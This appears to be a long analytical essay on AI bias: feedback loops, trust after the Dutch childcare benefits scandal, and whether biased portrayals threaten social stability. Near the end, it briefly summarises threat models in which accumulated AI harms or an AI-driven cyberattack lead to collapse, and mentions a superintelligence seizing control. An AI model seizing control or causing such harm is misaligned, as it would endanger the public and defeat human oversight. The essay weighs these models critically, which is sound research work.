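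The weight varies a lot. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants copied a moderate bias almost in full, a weight near 1, while Spiro found a weight close to zero among skilled forecasters. Two studies cited in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* suggest that independent people dampen such loops. In one, AI-only groups lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance. The other offers preliminary evidence that opinions ended up less polarised in mixed groups.

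### Training on generated text

The same formula applies when models train on text that other models wrote, with w as the share of generated text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) tested this by repeatedly training language models on synthetic versions of a collection of short biographies. Demographic disparities grew most when a model trained repeatedly on its own output. They grew well before the usual signs of deterioration appeared, even while the models were getting better at predicting text, so a developer who tracked only general quality could miss the problem.

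That experiment is a deliberately harsh test, since developers can filter generated text and mix in human writing. Fresh human text reduces w but brings in whatever bias its writers have. To reduce the bias below that level, developers have to correct the data or the model, for example by rebalancing the generated biographies before training on them.

A feedback loop can also run through the people a system judges. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that many papers claim feedback loops reinforce bias, but that the causal effects have not been clearly understood. It distinguishes loops that change which people the system judges from loops that change the people themselves. In hiring, rejected applicants may stop applying, which leaves fewer people like them in the next model's data. Those who keep applying may have a longer gap in their work history each time, and a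 later model could reject them for that gap even if it has no bias against their group.

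## Whether biased models reduce trust, and when distrust is justified

A model's bias spreads less easily if people stop trusting the model. Yet *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), which draws on case studies and interviews with professionals, counts the erosion of public trust among the harms of biased AI. Whether a loss of trust does harm depends on what people stop trusting and whether it deserved their trust.

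### Trust and trustworthiness

Someone who trusts a model expects its output to be right and will act on it without much checking, but the model is trustworthy only if it is accurate and fair at the task. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews research on how well people's trust is calibrated, including automation bias, the tendency to put too much confidence in automated recommendations.

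Suppose a marking tool correctly marks 95 of 100 maths answers but only 75 of 100 essays, because it takes marks off for non-native phrasing. A teacher working alone correctly marks 85 of each. Whether the teacher always follows the tool or always ignores it, 170 of the 200 marks are correct. Using the tool for maths and marking the essays by hand raises the total to 180. Learning about the bias is therefore useful if it makes the teacher trust the essay marks less, but if the teacher loses trust in AI generally, the gain in maths is lost.

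People can also lose trust in different things. A rejected applicant may blame the screening software, the employer that bought it, or the group whose members seem to get all the interviews. These kinds of trust need not move together. Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in Parliament at 10-year low* reports that the share of Dutch people who trust others rose from 58% in 2012 to 66% in 2022, although trust in parliament ended that period at a record low. (The question was about people in general, so it doesn't show how far ethnic groups trust one another.)

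### What people do when they learn of a bias

People who think a model is biased tend to trust it less. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduced a questionnaire scale for perceived bias in chatbots that people use for emotional support. Higher scores were associated with lower trust and less perceived benefit. The paper concludes that perceived bias erodes trust, but the effect could also run the other way, since people who already dislike chatbots may be quicker to suspect them of bias.

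The experiments that warned people about political slant give better evidence of cause and effect. One warning helped people resist a chatbot's persuasion, but another made them resist its accurate corrections, so distrust can be misplaced.

In a survey of students, *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) found that 89% knew AI can be biased, but only 41% confirmed having encountered such bias, and 37% were unsure. This is unsurprising because users don't see the answers the model would have given other people. Only 16.3% were comfortable with AI in hiring and 10.2% accepted AI-graded video interviews, yet 87% used ChatGPT.

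The paper takes this as a sign that knowing about bias in principle does too little to protect people in practice. That may be true, but the answers are also consistent with each other. A student can reasonably use a chatbot to draft an essay, where she can reject bad suggestions, and still object to software that decides whether she gets a job.

What people say about distrusting AI is also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, even reviewers who rated the assistant's advice as poor shifted their choices strongly towards it. A survey showing widespread distrust of AI is therefore weak evidence that human reviewers will catch its mistakes.

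### Biased machines and biased people

People may be more forgiving of a biased machine than of a biased person. The main evidence is eight studies by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a human recruiter or an algorithm that rated CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story was based on a tool that Amazon built and scrapped, which marked down CVs containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Participants then rated how much prejudice had motivated the decisions.

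Across the studies, people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, mainly because they thought the algorithm less capable of prejudice. The samples included Americans, a nationally representative group in Britain and technology workers in Norway. Knowing more about AI did not remove the difference, but people were angrier when the algorithm's programmers were men at a company known for sexism.

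One of the same researchers also found nearly the opposite. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 participants, in which people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. This was a conference poster, and it is unclear why the results differ. The eight studies are stronger evidence, but they don't settle the matter.

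How people respond to a biased model may depend largely on whom they are asked to judge. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), discrimination led people to blame an AI system's developer and user more, but they seemed to underreact to the system itself. The paper also cites earlier work in which people became more likely to endorse a stereotype after an algorithm made an unfair decision. If that holds up, a biased model could damage relations between groups in a way that an openly prejudiced manager would not, because someone who believes the software is objective may take its rejection of women as evidence that women are less suited to the job.

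These studies mostly predate the wide use of chatbots. People may see a system that talks as more capable of prejudice than one that assigns star ratings, which would shrink the difference in outrage. This is a guess, and testing it would require repeating the experiments with chatbots.

### Whether the institution loses trust

Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company responsible, or to find it legally liable, when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. People also gave the company less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality. An employer might therefore do the same harm with less damage to its reputation by using software, so a lack of public anger is not evidence that the software is fair.

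The professionals interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* thought that repeated biased or unexplained decisions eventually damage confidence in the institution. This is plausible, but interviews cannot measure how much confidence falls. Bal and Stok, who studied trust in the Dutch tax authority through interviews and survey data, likewise argue that fair dealing on both sides is crucial to trust. These findings may not apply to schools or newsrooms, because pupils usually know their teacher well enough to judge the teacher separately from the software, and readers can switch to another newspaper.

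### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known case to test trust in institutions comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The case involved a predictive system, not a generative one, and the harm was allocative because families lost money they were entitled to.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the system the authority adopted in 2013. The "risk classification model" scored each childcare benefit application on how likely it was to contain errors, and it adjusted itself as it processed more cases. One of its inputs was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores.

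When the model selected parents, the authority suspended their benefits and investigated them. Officials could not see which information had produced a score. They asked parents for more evidence, but often would not tell them what was missing. A forgotten signature or a late payment could lead to a demand to repay the full amount at once. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to recover money whether or not an accusation was correct.

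Some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

The model was only one cause of the scandal, and Amnesty calls it "a small but important" aspect. The false accusations began years before 2013. The Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*, dates the focus on fraud to 2009 and the tougher policy to 2010. The country's highest administrative court upheld the "all or nothing" approach to repayment. Officials also discriminated without using the model. An internal investigation into a separate blacklist found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud (WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over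 personal data list*, 2022). In 2024, a second parliamentary inquiry concluded that all three branches of government had been blind to the injustice (Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*).

Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million. The regulator's chairman said that unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

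### Dutch trust since 2021

Several surveys tracked trust afterwards. This table combines annual figures from Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* with grades out of 10 from two official surveys. Benefit recipients graded the benefits agency in Dienst Toeslagen's *Belevingsonderzoek toeslaggerechtigden en maatschappelijke intermediairs 2025* (2025), and private taxpayers graded the tax authority in Belastingdienst's *Fiscale Monitor 2025* (2025).

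| Measure | 2020 | Lowest figure since | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in parliament | 53.2% | 24.6% (2025) | 24.6% |
| Trust in civil servants | 49.7% | 42.5% (2022) | 47.1% |
| Recipients' grade for the benefits agency | 6.50 | 6.03 (2021) | 6.93 |
| Taxpayers' grade for the tax authority | 6.45 | 5.92 (2023) | 6.44 |

Trust in parliament fell sharply, but the timing makes it hard to say how much the scandal contributed. The pandemic had raised trust from 44% in early 2020 to 58% at the end of that year. Trust was still 53% in the quarter when the government resigned, then fell to 41% in the next, close to its early 2020 level. The steepest part of the fall may therefore have been mostly the pandemic increase wearing off.

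The share of people who gave the Dutch government a passing grade fell from two-thirds in October 2020 to 46% in April 2021. When researchers asked why, people often named the allowance scandal, but also the stalled talks on forming a new coalition (Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021)). Rutte's party had still won the most seats in the March election, and he went on to lead the next government.

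Other causes became more important over time. Dutch News (2022) reported that distrust first appeared during the pandemic, when vaccinations started late, and that the scandal and the Groningen gas extraction crisis magnified it. Another government collapsed in 2025, the year of the lowest figure. Trust in government also fell elsewhere. According to the OECD (2024), it dropped by 5 points in the Netherlands between 2021 and 2023, and by an average of 2.4 points across the 18 countries with data. Dutch trust remained above the OECD average.

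National averages are also almost useless for measuring the victims' trust. About 26,000 parents were wrongly accused in a country with some 15 million people aged 15 or over. Even if all those parents had lost all trust in parliament, the national figure would have fallen by less than 0.2 percentage points. Any larger fall had to come from people who only heard about the scandal.

Recipients' ratings of the benefits agency itself seem more relevant. They fell in 2021, when 31% gave it a failing grade, but the same share had done so in 2015, three years before the scandal became public. By 2025 only 16% did, and the average grade was the highest since the survey began in 2010. This survey does not report victims' ratings separately either. It weights four benefits equally, so childcare benefit makes up only a quarter of the result. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired the second inquiry, said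 in a speech on its findings that some victims' trust in the state cannot be repaired (van Nispen, 2024).

A better grade doesn't necessarily mean that people trust an agency more, or that they should. Recipients' satisfaction with the telephone helpline rose from 2.79 to 3.64 out of 5 between 2023 and 2025. They may therefore think better of the agency without knowing any more about how it selects people for checks. At the tax authority, the average grade given by private taxpayers rose between 2024 and 2025, but their trust score fell from 3.2 to 3.0 out of 5. A change in the questions explains only part of that fall.

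Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports that the data protection authority warned that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" since the first inquiry. The warning was about government in general, so it does not show that the benefits agency still discriminates. But it gives people with foreign backgrounds a sensible reason to remain wary, even if the average recipient is now satisfied.

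That wariness harms eligible families if it stops them from claiming. A parent deciding whether to apply again needs to know whether nationality still affects who gets checked, and whether she can correct a mistake before the payments stop. Amnesty's proposals for a public register of government algorithms and for meaningful explanations to the people affected would help. The agency could also publish how often its checks wrongly flag Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

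## Does representational harm threaten social stability?

Some families lost their savings and homes in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and the government resigned over it. A demeaning portrayal takes no money from anyone, so any threat it poses to a whole society must come through a longer chain of events. Social stability means a society's capacity to settle conflicts through working institutions, without widespread violence or breakdown. The Netherlands stayed stable by this definition, since parliament investigated the scandal and elections went ahead.

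### The argument in four premises

The claim that harmful portrayals threaten stability rests on four premises:

1. Generative models portray some social groups in skewed ways.
2. Exposure to these portrayals changes what people believe about the groups or how they treat them.
3. These changes lead to lasting exclusion of the groups, or to lasting grievance among their members.
4. Exclusion or grievance, combined with other stresses such as unemployment, leads to unrest or to the failure of institutions.

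All four steps have to hold for the same group in the same place. If the first were certain and each of the others had an even chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a one-in-eight chance of being true. Nobody knows the real odds, but an argument like this can be weak even when no step is far-fetched. If any step fails, the portrayals may still wrong the people they depict without endangering society.

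### Unfair AI as a social stressor

*Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society* (Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-developed account of how unfair AI could lead to unrest. It describes a feedback loop in which biased decisions change people's lives, and records of those lives become training data for the next model. For example, if a sentencing tool recommends longer prison terms for one group, people in that group may find it harder to rebuild their lives after release and may reoffend more often. The next version of the tool is then trained on data in which the group does reoffend more.

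Biases in different fields can also reinforce each other, because poor health makes it harder to study and work. As the affected group falls further behind, its members protest. Institutions may keep the software anyway, because they have built their work around it or lack the staff to replace it. Some protesters may then turn to violence.

Bohdal and colleagues describe unfair AI as one of several social stressors and do not expect it to destabilize society alone. The other stressor they discuss most is climate change. They cite research suggesting that a severe drought contributed to the 2011 Syrian uprising, which became a civil war. They also believe developers and institutions can avoid the worst outcomes.

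Nearly all their examples are of allocative harm, in hiring, mortgages, prison sentences and medical diagnosis. In one investigation they cite, mortgage applicants of colour were 40% to 80% more likely to be rejected than white applicants. A family that cannot get a mortgage has a concrete loss to protest about. They give language models one short paragraph, where they say that generated content can influence people and should not contain prejudices. The claim that biased portrayals lead to unrest therefore needs separate support.

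Bohdal and colleagues suggest one way minor harms could matter. Face recognition that often fails for Black women may be only an inconvenience, but it can remind someone of a time when software treated them unfairly in something important, and make them angrier. A stereotyped story could have the same effect on someone whom a bank's software has just turned down. If so, stereotyped portrayals mostly add to existing grievances, and they matter most where people are also losing jobs, loans or benefits. This is plausible, but the paper includes no test of it.

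### Does bias compound?

Bohdal and colleagues compare the growth of bias to compound interest. If b₀ is the bias of the first systems, β is the amplification rate and t is the number of model generations since then, compounding gives:

bias after t generations = b₀ × βᵗ

Each generation multiplies the bias by β, so the bias stays the same when β is 1. They expect β to be above 1 but give no estimate. If β were 1.05, the bias would grow by 5% per generation and by about 63% over ten generations (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). It would double in about 14 generations.

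There is some evidence that a single round of training amplifies bias. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) analysed data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Common models trained on these biased data produced predictions that were meaningfully more biased than the data. This supports a β above 1 for one step, but it does not show that bias is amplified again when the next model is trained on the results.

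The hiring audits do not fit the formula. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. If each generation amplified the gap by 5%, it would have reached 2.71 points after five generations. Instead, later models showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names. A positive β cannot produce that result, because the product of two positive numbers is never negative.

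However, the audits are an imperfect test of the feedback loop, which concerns tools that learn from the outcomes of earlier decisions. The audited chatbots came from several developers, and there is no sign that any of them learned from GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring choices. The audits do suggest that developers' corrections can outweigh any amplification, and the formula has no term for these corrections. But developers do not correct every bias, as the penalty for African American English shows.

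The formula also has no term for independent human judgement. It is the same as the earlier formula for people and models that learn from each other, but with all the weight (w = 1) on the model's output. The table uses a β of 1.05, and a gap of 2.12 points for both the first model and independent human decisions:

| Model generations later | Gap if models learn only from model output (w = 1) | Gap if half the weight is on independent human decisions (w = 0.5) |
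|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 3.45 | 2.23 |
| 20 | 5.62 | 2.23 |

With half the weight on human decisions, the bias levels off about 5% above its starting point. It grows without limit only if more than 95% of the weight is on the model's output.

Real biases also have limits. Complexity Science Hub's *Experts Urge Complex Systems Approach to Assess AI Risks* describes a simulation by Dániel Kondor and colleagues of a social network with 2,000 members, 30% of them from a minority. Members tended to link to others in their own group. Five links moved in each round, and higher-ranked members were more likely to gain them. Over 60 rounds, the minority's share of the top 10% fell from 23.4% to 21.8%.

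The minority's shortfall from its 30% share of the network therefore grew from 6.6 to 8.2 percentage points, or by about 0.4% a round. Growth of 5% a round would have taken it to 123 points, which is impossible because the shortfall can't exceed 30. A round of the simulation is a much smaller event than a new generation of models, so the two rates are not comparable. Still, the shortfall grew slowly in this simulation, although the co-author Fariba Karimi warns that long-term risks "can escalate exponentially".

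Feedback can even reduce a disadvantage. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) models a bank whose decisions change its future applicants, because repaying a loan raises a person's credit score and defaulting lowers it. If the bank gives more weight to the worst-off group without accepting fewer people from any other, both the bank and that group can be better off in the long run. The bank's gain depends on whether lending to applicants who are only just worth the risk makes them better future customers than rejecting them would. However, a loan can become a burdensome debt as well as pay for training that leads to a raise, and the paper cites earlier work in which fairness rules harmed the disadvantaged group over time.

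The amplification rate therefore depends on what a decision does to people, how much of the training data comes from models, and whether anyone corrects the result. Bohdal and colleagues recommend a science of repeated bias amplification to study such questions, which would be more useful than assuming a single value for β.

### Risks that accumulate until a shock

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the broader argument that existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, could build gradually. Under this accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken markets, institutions and trust until a shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. People usually picture existential risk from AI as a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

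Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional scenario set in 2040. Fake content has degraded public debate, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

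Bias plays only a small part in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Propaganda exploits existing prejudices and discriminatory profiling worsens inequality, but a cyberattack, job losses, surveillance and deliberate manipulation cause most of the damage. Kasirzadeh also acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications.

The hypothesis holds only if AI causes damage faster than institutions can repair it, so showing that AI causes many harms isn't enough to establish it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a society's resilience starts at 100, and that each year disruptions remove 3 points and repairs restore 2. After 30 years resilience is down to 70, and a shock of 80, which the society could have survived at the start, causes collapse. If repairs restored 3 points a year, resilience would stay at 100 and the society would survive the same shock.

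Kasirzadeh discusses two objections:

- Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a fair point about how damage spreads, but the same connections also let countries share vaccines and lend each other money.
- The hypothesis is too complicated to be useful for prediction. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage because it encourages people to monitor how harms interact.

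Monitoring would help, but the hypothesis is hard to test because Kasirzadeh does not specify how much accumulated harm would be critical. Ten calm years might mean that the hypothesis is false, or that society has not yet reached the critical level. For the same reason, supporters cannot show that a particular harm has brought collapse closer.

The hypothesis would be more testable if researchers chose some institutions in advance and measured how quickly they recover after each scandal or crisis. If AI is wearing down resilience, recovery should become slower or less complete, especially where biased systems are widely used. A single case is not enough. After the Dutch scandal, for example, benefit recipients came to rate the benefits agency more highly than before, while trust in parliament kept falling for reasons that had little to do with software.

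*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a similar account that doesn't involve bias. It describes how AI harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, new weapons, unemployment and the concentration of wealth could make one another worse and lead to catastrophe. In this model, unrest has economic causes. As inequality rises, more people compete for a place in the elite, and those who fail try to overthrow it with the support of an alienated public. Bales says the list of harms is not complete, so leaving out biased portrayals doesn't mean they are harmless. But if AI did cause mass unemployment, unrest could follow even if every model portrayed every group fairly.

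### From portrayal to lasting grievance

There is good evidence that models portray groups in skewed ways, but the skews differ between models and change with new versions, which may make it hard for people to build a movement around them. However, models from different developers often make similar mistakes, so most may share some stereotypes.

The experiments with slanted text and pictures found mostly modest effects on beliefs, and the effects of persuasive conversations usually shrank over time. But the longest field experiment lasted only eight weeks. Children who grow up with these systems will see their output for years, and no experiment has measured the effects of exposure nearly that long.

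Even if beliefs change, lasting exclusion or grievance doesn't necessarily follow. It could result if the audience treats the group worse, for example by hiring fewer of its members, or if members of the group take offence, which can happen without anyone else changing their mind.

Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014), in *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, set out what has to happen before inequality becomes the kind of grievance that leads to political violence. People must compare their group with others, conclude that the difference is unjust, and blame those who run the state. Biased portrayals meet these conditions poorly:

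- Comparison is difficult because each user sees only their own conversations. It took a count of 500,000 stories to show how often "Maria" was the struggling student.
- The sense of injustice may be weaker, since most of the evidence suggests that people feel less outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does.
- The obvious party to blame is a technology company. People who are angry with a company can sue it or use a competitor, and they have no particular reason to attack the government.

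These conditions are easier to meet when a public body makes a visible decision. During the pandemic, the UK used an algorithm to set school exam grades. According to Valerie Hafez, a co-author of Kondor's, 40% of students received lower marks than they could reasonably have expected, and pupils from disadvantaged communities suffered most. Pupils could compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and they knew that the government was responsible. They protested, and within days the government dropped the algorithm's grades. The grievance caused some unrest, but institutions dealt with it. The harm was also allocative, because university places depended on the grades.

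A portrayal could come closer to threatening social stability if a government were behind it. If a state required its official chatbot to describe a minority as disloyal, members of that minority would know whom to blame and might reasonably expect worse treatment to follow.

The best argument that portrayals contribute to unrest is that they influence whom people blame for other problems. Buhaug and colleagues note that mass media help create group identities to which people feel strongly committed. When many people lose their jobs, some will blame employers and others will blame immigrants, and years of stories that portray immigrants as criminals could make blaming immigrants more common. A stereotype could then affect whom unrest targets without being its original cause. This effect would be hard to detect in an experiment run in quiet times.

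### Group inequality and civil war

The step from grievance to violence has a large literature behind it. Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug (2013), in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War*, argue that political and economic inequalities between ethnic groups create grievances that can motivate civil war. Many researchers had rejected such explanations, because countries with more unequal incomes did not seem to have more wars. Buhaug and colleagues answered that organised groups fight civil wars, so researchers should measure inequality between groups, not between individuals. They used two main measures:

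- Economic: the country's average income divided by the average income of its poorest ethnic group.
- Political: the size of the largest group that the state discriminates against, divided by the combined size of that group and the groups in power.

If the average income is $6,000 and the poorest group's average is $2,000, the economic measure is 6,000 / 2,000 = 3. If the state discriminates against a group making up 20% of the population, and groups making up 60% hold power, the political measure is 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25.

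Buhaug and colleagues examined 183 outbreaks of conflict between a government and a rebel group from 1960 to 2005, each with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. The risk of conflict was higher in countries that scored higher on either measure, while ordinary income inequality made no detectable difference. Political discrimination had about as large an effect as ethnic diversity. In a simpler version of the analysis, the predicted risk was nearly three times as high in very diverse countries as in very homogeneous ones. One weakness is that the economic data cover only 1990.

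These results support the claim that group inequality can contribute to war, but they concern poverty and power. *Political Exclusion and Civil War*, a chapter in the book by Cederman and colleagues, defines exclusion as being shut out of central executive power. They use the researcher Frances Stewart's concept of group inequality, which also includes differences in "cultural status", the part closest to misrecognition. Buhaug and colleagues left cultural status out of their measures, so their study provides no evidence that a group with money and a share of power becomes more likely to rebel because others portray it badly.

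Critics doubt that grievances explain much, even when they concern power. A long-standing objection is that nearly every country has resentful groups, but few have civil wars. On this view, war depends on whether rebels have the money and organisation to fight. De Soysa, Finseraas and Vadlamannati (2024) compared the two explanations for 1990 to 2017 in *Group Grievances, Opportunity, and the Onset of Civil War*. They found that economic freedom was a better predictor of civil war than the political factors that cause group grievances. They argue that free markets and private ownership reduce the profits of the illegal trade that helps rebels survive.

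Buhaug and colleagues accept that rebels need resources but reply that stronger grievances make it easier to organise. Both explanations could be partly right. But if the critics are right, an additional grievance about portrayals would matter even less, because it doesn't provide weapons or money.

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examined whether grievances over exclusion had led to war in 15 major civil wars that began after the Cold War and in which rebels represented excluded ethnic groups. In nine cases, members of the group first organised against their exclusion, and war followed. In the other six, earlier armed conflict had caused the exclusion.

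The government's response was crucial in the nine cases. Some governments made no real concessions and used violence indiscriminately, which drove more people to support armed resistance. Others mixed concessions with rejection, which helped the group organise but did not reduce its demands. Both responses were typical of states too weak to follow a consistent policy.

All 15 cases ended in war, so the study can't show how often excluded groups remain peaceful. A review it cites found only mixed evidence linking group inequality to nonviolent protest, so findings about civil war may not apply to strikes or demonstrations. The government's response also matters, which weakens any direct link between biased AI and violence. The same biased chatbot is much less dangerous in a country with working courts and elections than in one where soldiers fire on protesters.

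### Hate radio in Rwanda

The most extreme evidence that media can contribute to violence comes from the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the station's effect by comparing villages where hills blocked its signal with nearby villages that could receive it. Participation in the violence was higher where reception was better. He estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the overall violence. Part of the effect spread from villages with reception to their neighbours.

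Scott Straus had argued in a 2007 article, *What Is the Relationship between Hate Radio and Violence?*, that the station was not a main cause of the genocide. He compared where and when people could hear it with where and when the killing began, studied the broadcasts and interviewed perpetrators, many of whom had joined after face-to-face recruitment or pressure. He concluded that radio had some effect, but only because a campaign of violence was already under way.

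The two studies disagree less than it may seem. If the station accounted for a tenth of the violence, nine-tenths had other causes, and Straus may be right about the main ones. But a tenth of the violence in a genocide still means an enormous number of victims, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is a strong reason not to dismiss the effects of media.

We can learn little about unintended stereotypes from RTLM, which differed from a biased chatbot in almost every relevant way. Its presenters intended to incite hatred, told listeners that Tutsi were a threat and at times named people to attack. Many people heard the same message at once and knew that others had too, which made it easier to act together. Militias and officials were ready to organise the killing. A story about a grateful Priya contains no call to action and reaches one reader, who has no reason to think that anyone else is about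 to act on it.

Propagandists could use generative models to write incitement and adapt it to each listener. This danger comes from the propagandist's intentions, so removing the stereotypes that a model produces by default would do little to prevent it. A model that refused to write incitement would help, even if its ordinary stories remained stereotyped.

Stereotypes could still make people more receptive to later propaganda. If readers already associate a group with crime, a politician may find it easier to persuade them that the group should be expelled. The Rwandan studies don't test this, because the country already had ethnic hostility and war when the station began broadcasting.

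### When corrections divide people

Attempts to remove a bias can also cause resentment. In February 2024, images from Google's Gemini led to accusations of anti-white bias. The dispute reached national policy in July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures.

Overcorrection may provoke people faster than the bias it is meant to fix, because it is easier to see. One screenshot of a Black soldier in Nazi uniform is enough to show that something is wrong, and a user can share it with millions of people. A single story about a struggling student called Maria doesn't reveal a bias, since some students called Maria do struggle. The skew appears only when someone counts the pattern across many stories. Overcorrection therefore meets the condition of easy comparison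 better than most stereotypes do.

Some conflict research suggests that groups in a strong position can also become a source of conflict. According to *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?*, studies have consistently found a higher risk of conflict when a group has recently lost executive power. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethno-nationalist Civil War*, found that in very unequal societies, both rich and poor groups fight more often than groups with average wealth. (Buhaug and colleagues found little sign of such an effect for rich groups when they compared whole countries.)

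But these groups had lost real power or had wealth to protect, while white Americans lost neither power nor wealth when Gemini refused to draw them. The episode divided opinion without causing violence, and Google withdrew the feature. This is better evidence that corrections for bias can cause political disputes than that they threaten stability.

Backlash can also make later corrections less effective, because people are less willing to believe a chatbot they think is biased against their side. If a badly designed correction convinces half the public that a model is partisan, that half may ignore the model when it contradicts a false rumour about a minority.

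Biases are still worth correcting, because an uncorrected bias also divides people once they learn of it, and the group it affects has the stronger complaint. But the kind of correction matters. Making a model treat equally qualified applicants from different groups alike gives neither group grounds for complaint, while adding diversity to every picture, including historical ones, is easy to criticize.

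### Serious but not cataclysmic

Some people who take bias seriously reject the comparison with catastrophes. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay from an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls biased loan and hiring systems "big problems" but "hardly cataclysmic". It contrasts them with COVID-19, which had killed almost 7 million people by then, and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which probably killed more than 200,000.

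The essay also argued that AI could only carry out specific tasks, which is no longer true. Its comparison of harms does not depend on that claim, because a more capable model is not necessarily more biased. The essay is right that no one has traced deaths on such a scale to biased software, let alone to biased portrayals. A weakness is that it compares bias with disasters that have already happened, while Kasirzadeh is concerned with damage that remains hidden until a shock.

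A more modest claim avoids this problem. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the idea of a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to but isn't itself a catastrophe. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity directly but could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. The paper applies the idea mainly to AI's effects on power and on the spread of information.

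Harmful portrayals could be a risk factor in this sense if they made groups less willing to cooperate in an emergency. For example, if official chatbots had repeatedly demeaned a minority, its members might ignore the government's health advice during an epidemic. This seems more likely than stereotypes causing a civil war. Researchers could study this effect by comparing how people respond to advice from systems that have portrayed their group well or badly.

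However, nearly any social problem could count as a risk factor, since bad schools, high rents and rude officials may also make people less cooperative. To justify special concern about biased portrayals, we would need an estimate of how much they add to the resentment that people already feel because of poverty, discrimination and older media, and no such estimate exists yet.

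## Should bias be classed as a societal risk?

Nobody has estimated how much biased portrayals add to a society's conflicts, but lawmakers and developers still have to decide which rules should cover them. If the law treats bias as a wrong to individuals, the people affected have to notice it and then complain or sue, usually after the damage is done. Classing bias as a societal risk requires developers to look for it before they release a model.

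The two approaches can coexist. Cars have to pass crash tests, and people hurt in a crash can still sue. The dispute is about whether AI systems should have to pass a similar test for bias.

### Reasons for the societal category

Individual complaints work badly when a harm is spread thinly across many people. Suppose a chatbot gives a million pupils stories in which the struggling student has a Latin American name. No single story is bad enough to take to court, and no pupil can show that the stories lowered her marks. Air pollution poses the same problem. A city may know that traffic fumes make people ill without knowing whose exhaust caused which case of asthma, so governments limit emissions instead of waiting for lawsuits.

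Pollution limits are based on estimates of how many people fall ill, but nobody has comparable figures for stereotyped stories. Where bias deprives people of jobs or money, claimants come forward, as the proposed class action against Workday shows. The argument that no individual claimants come forward is therefore most useful for stereotyped portrayals, where the evidence of harm is weakest.

Discrimination law also covers decisions better than portrayals. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex breaks the law in the EU and the United States, but a company whose image generator draws nearly every software engineer as a man probably doesn't. The EU's 2004 directive on the equal treatment of men and women as customers, for instance, does not apply to the content of media and advertising. A rule on societal risk could cover the portrayals that such laws leave out.

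Legislators may have left this gap on purpose, so that newspapers and artists would not have to justify every portrayal to an official. That is a good reason to exempt a novel, even one written with a chatbot's help, but it applies less strongly to AI-generated images that show an engineer as male when the user did not ask for a man.

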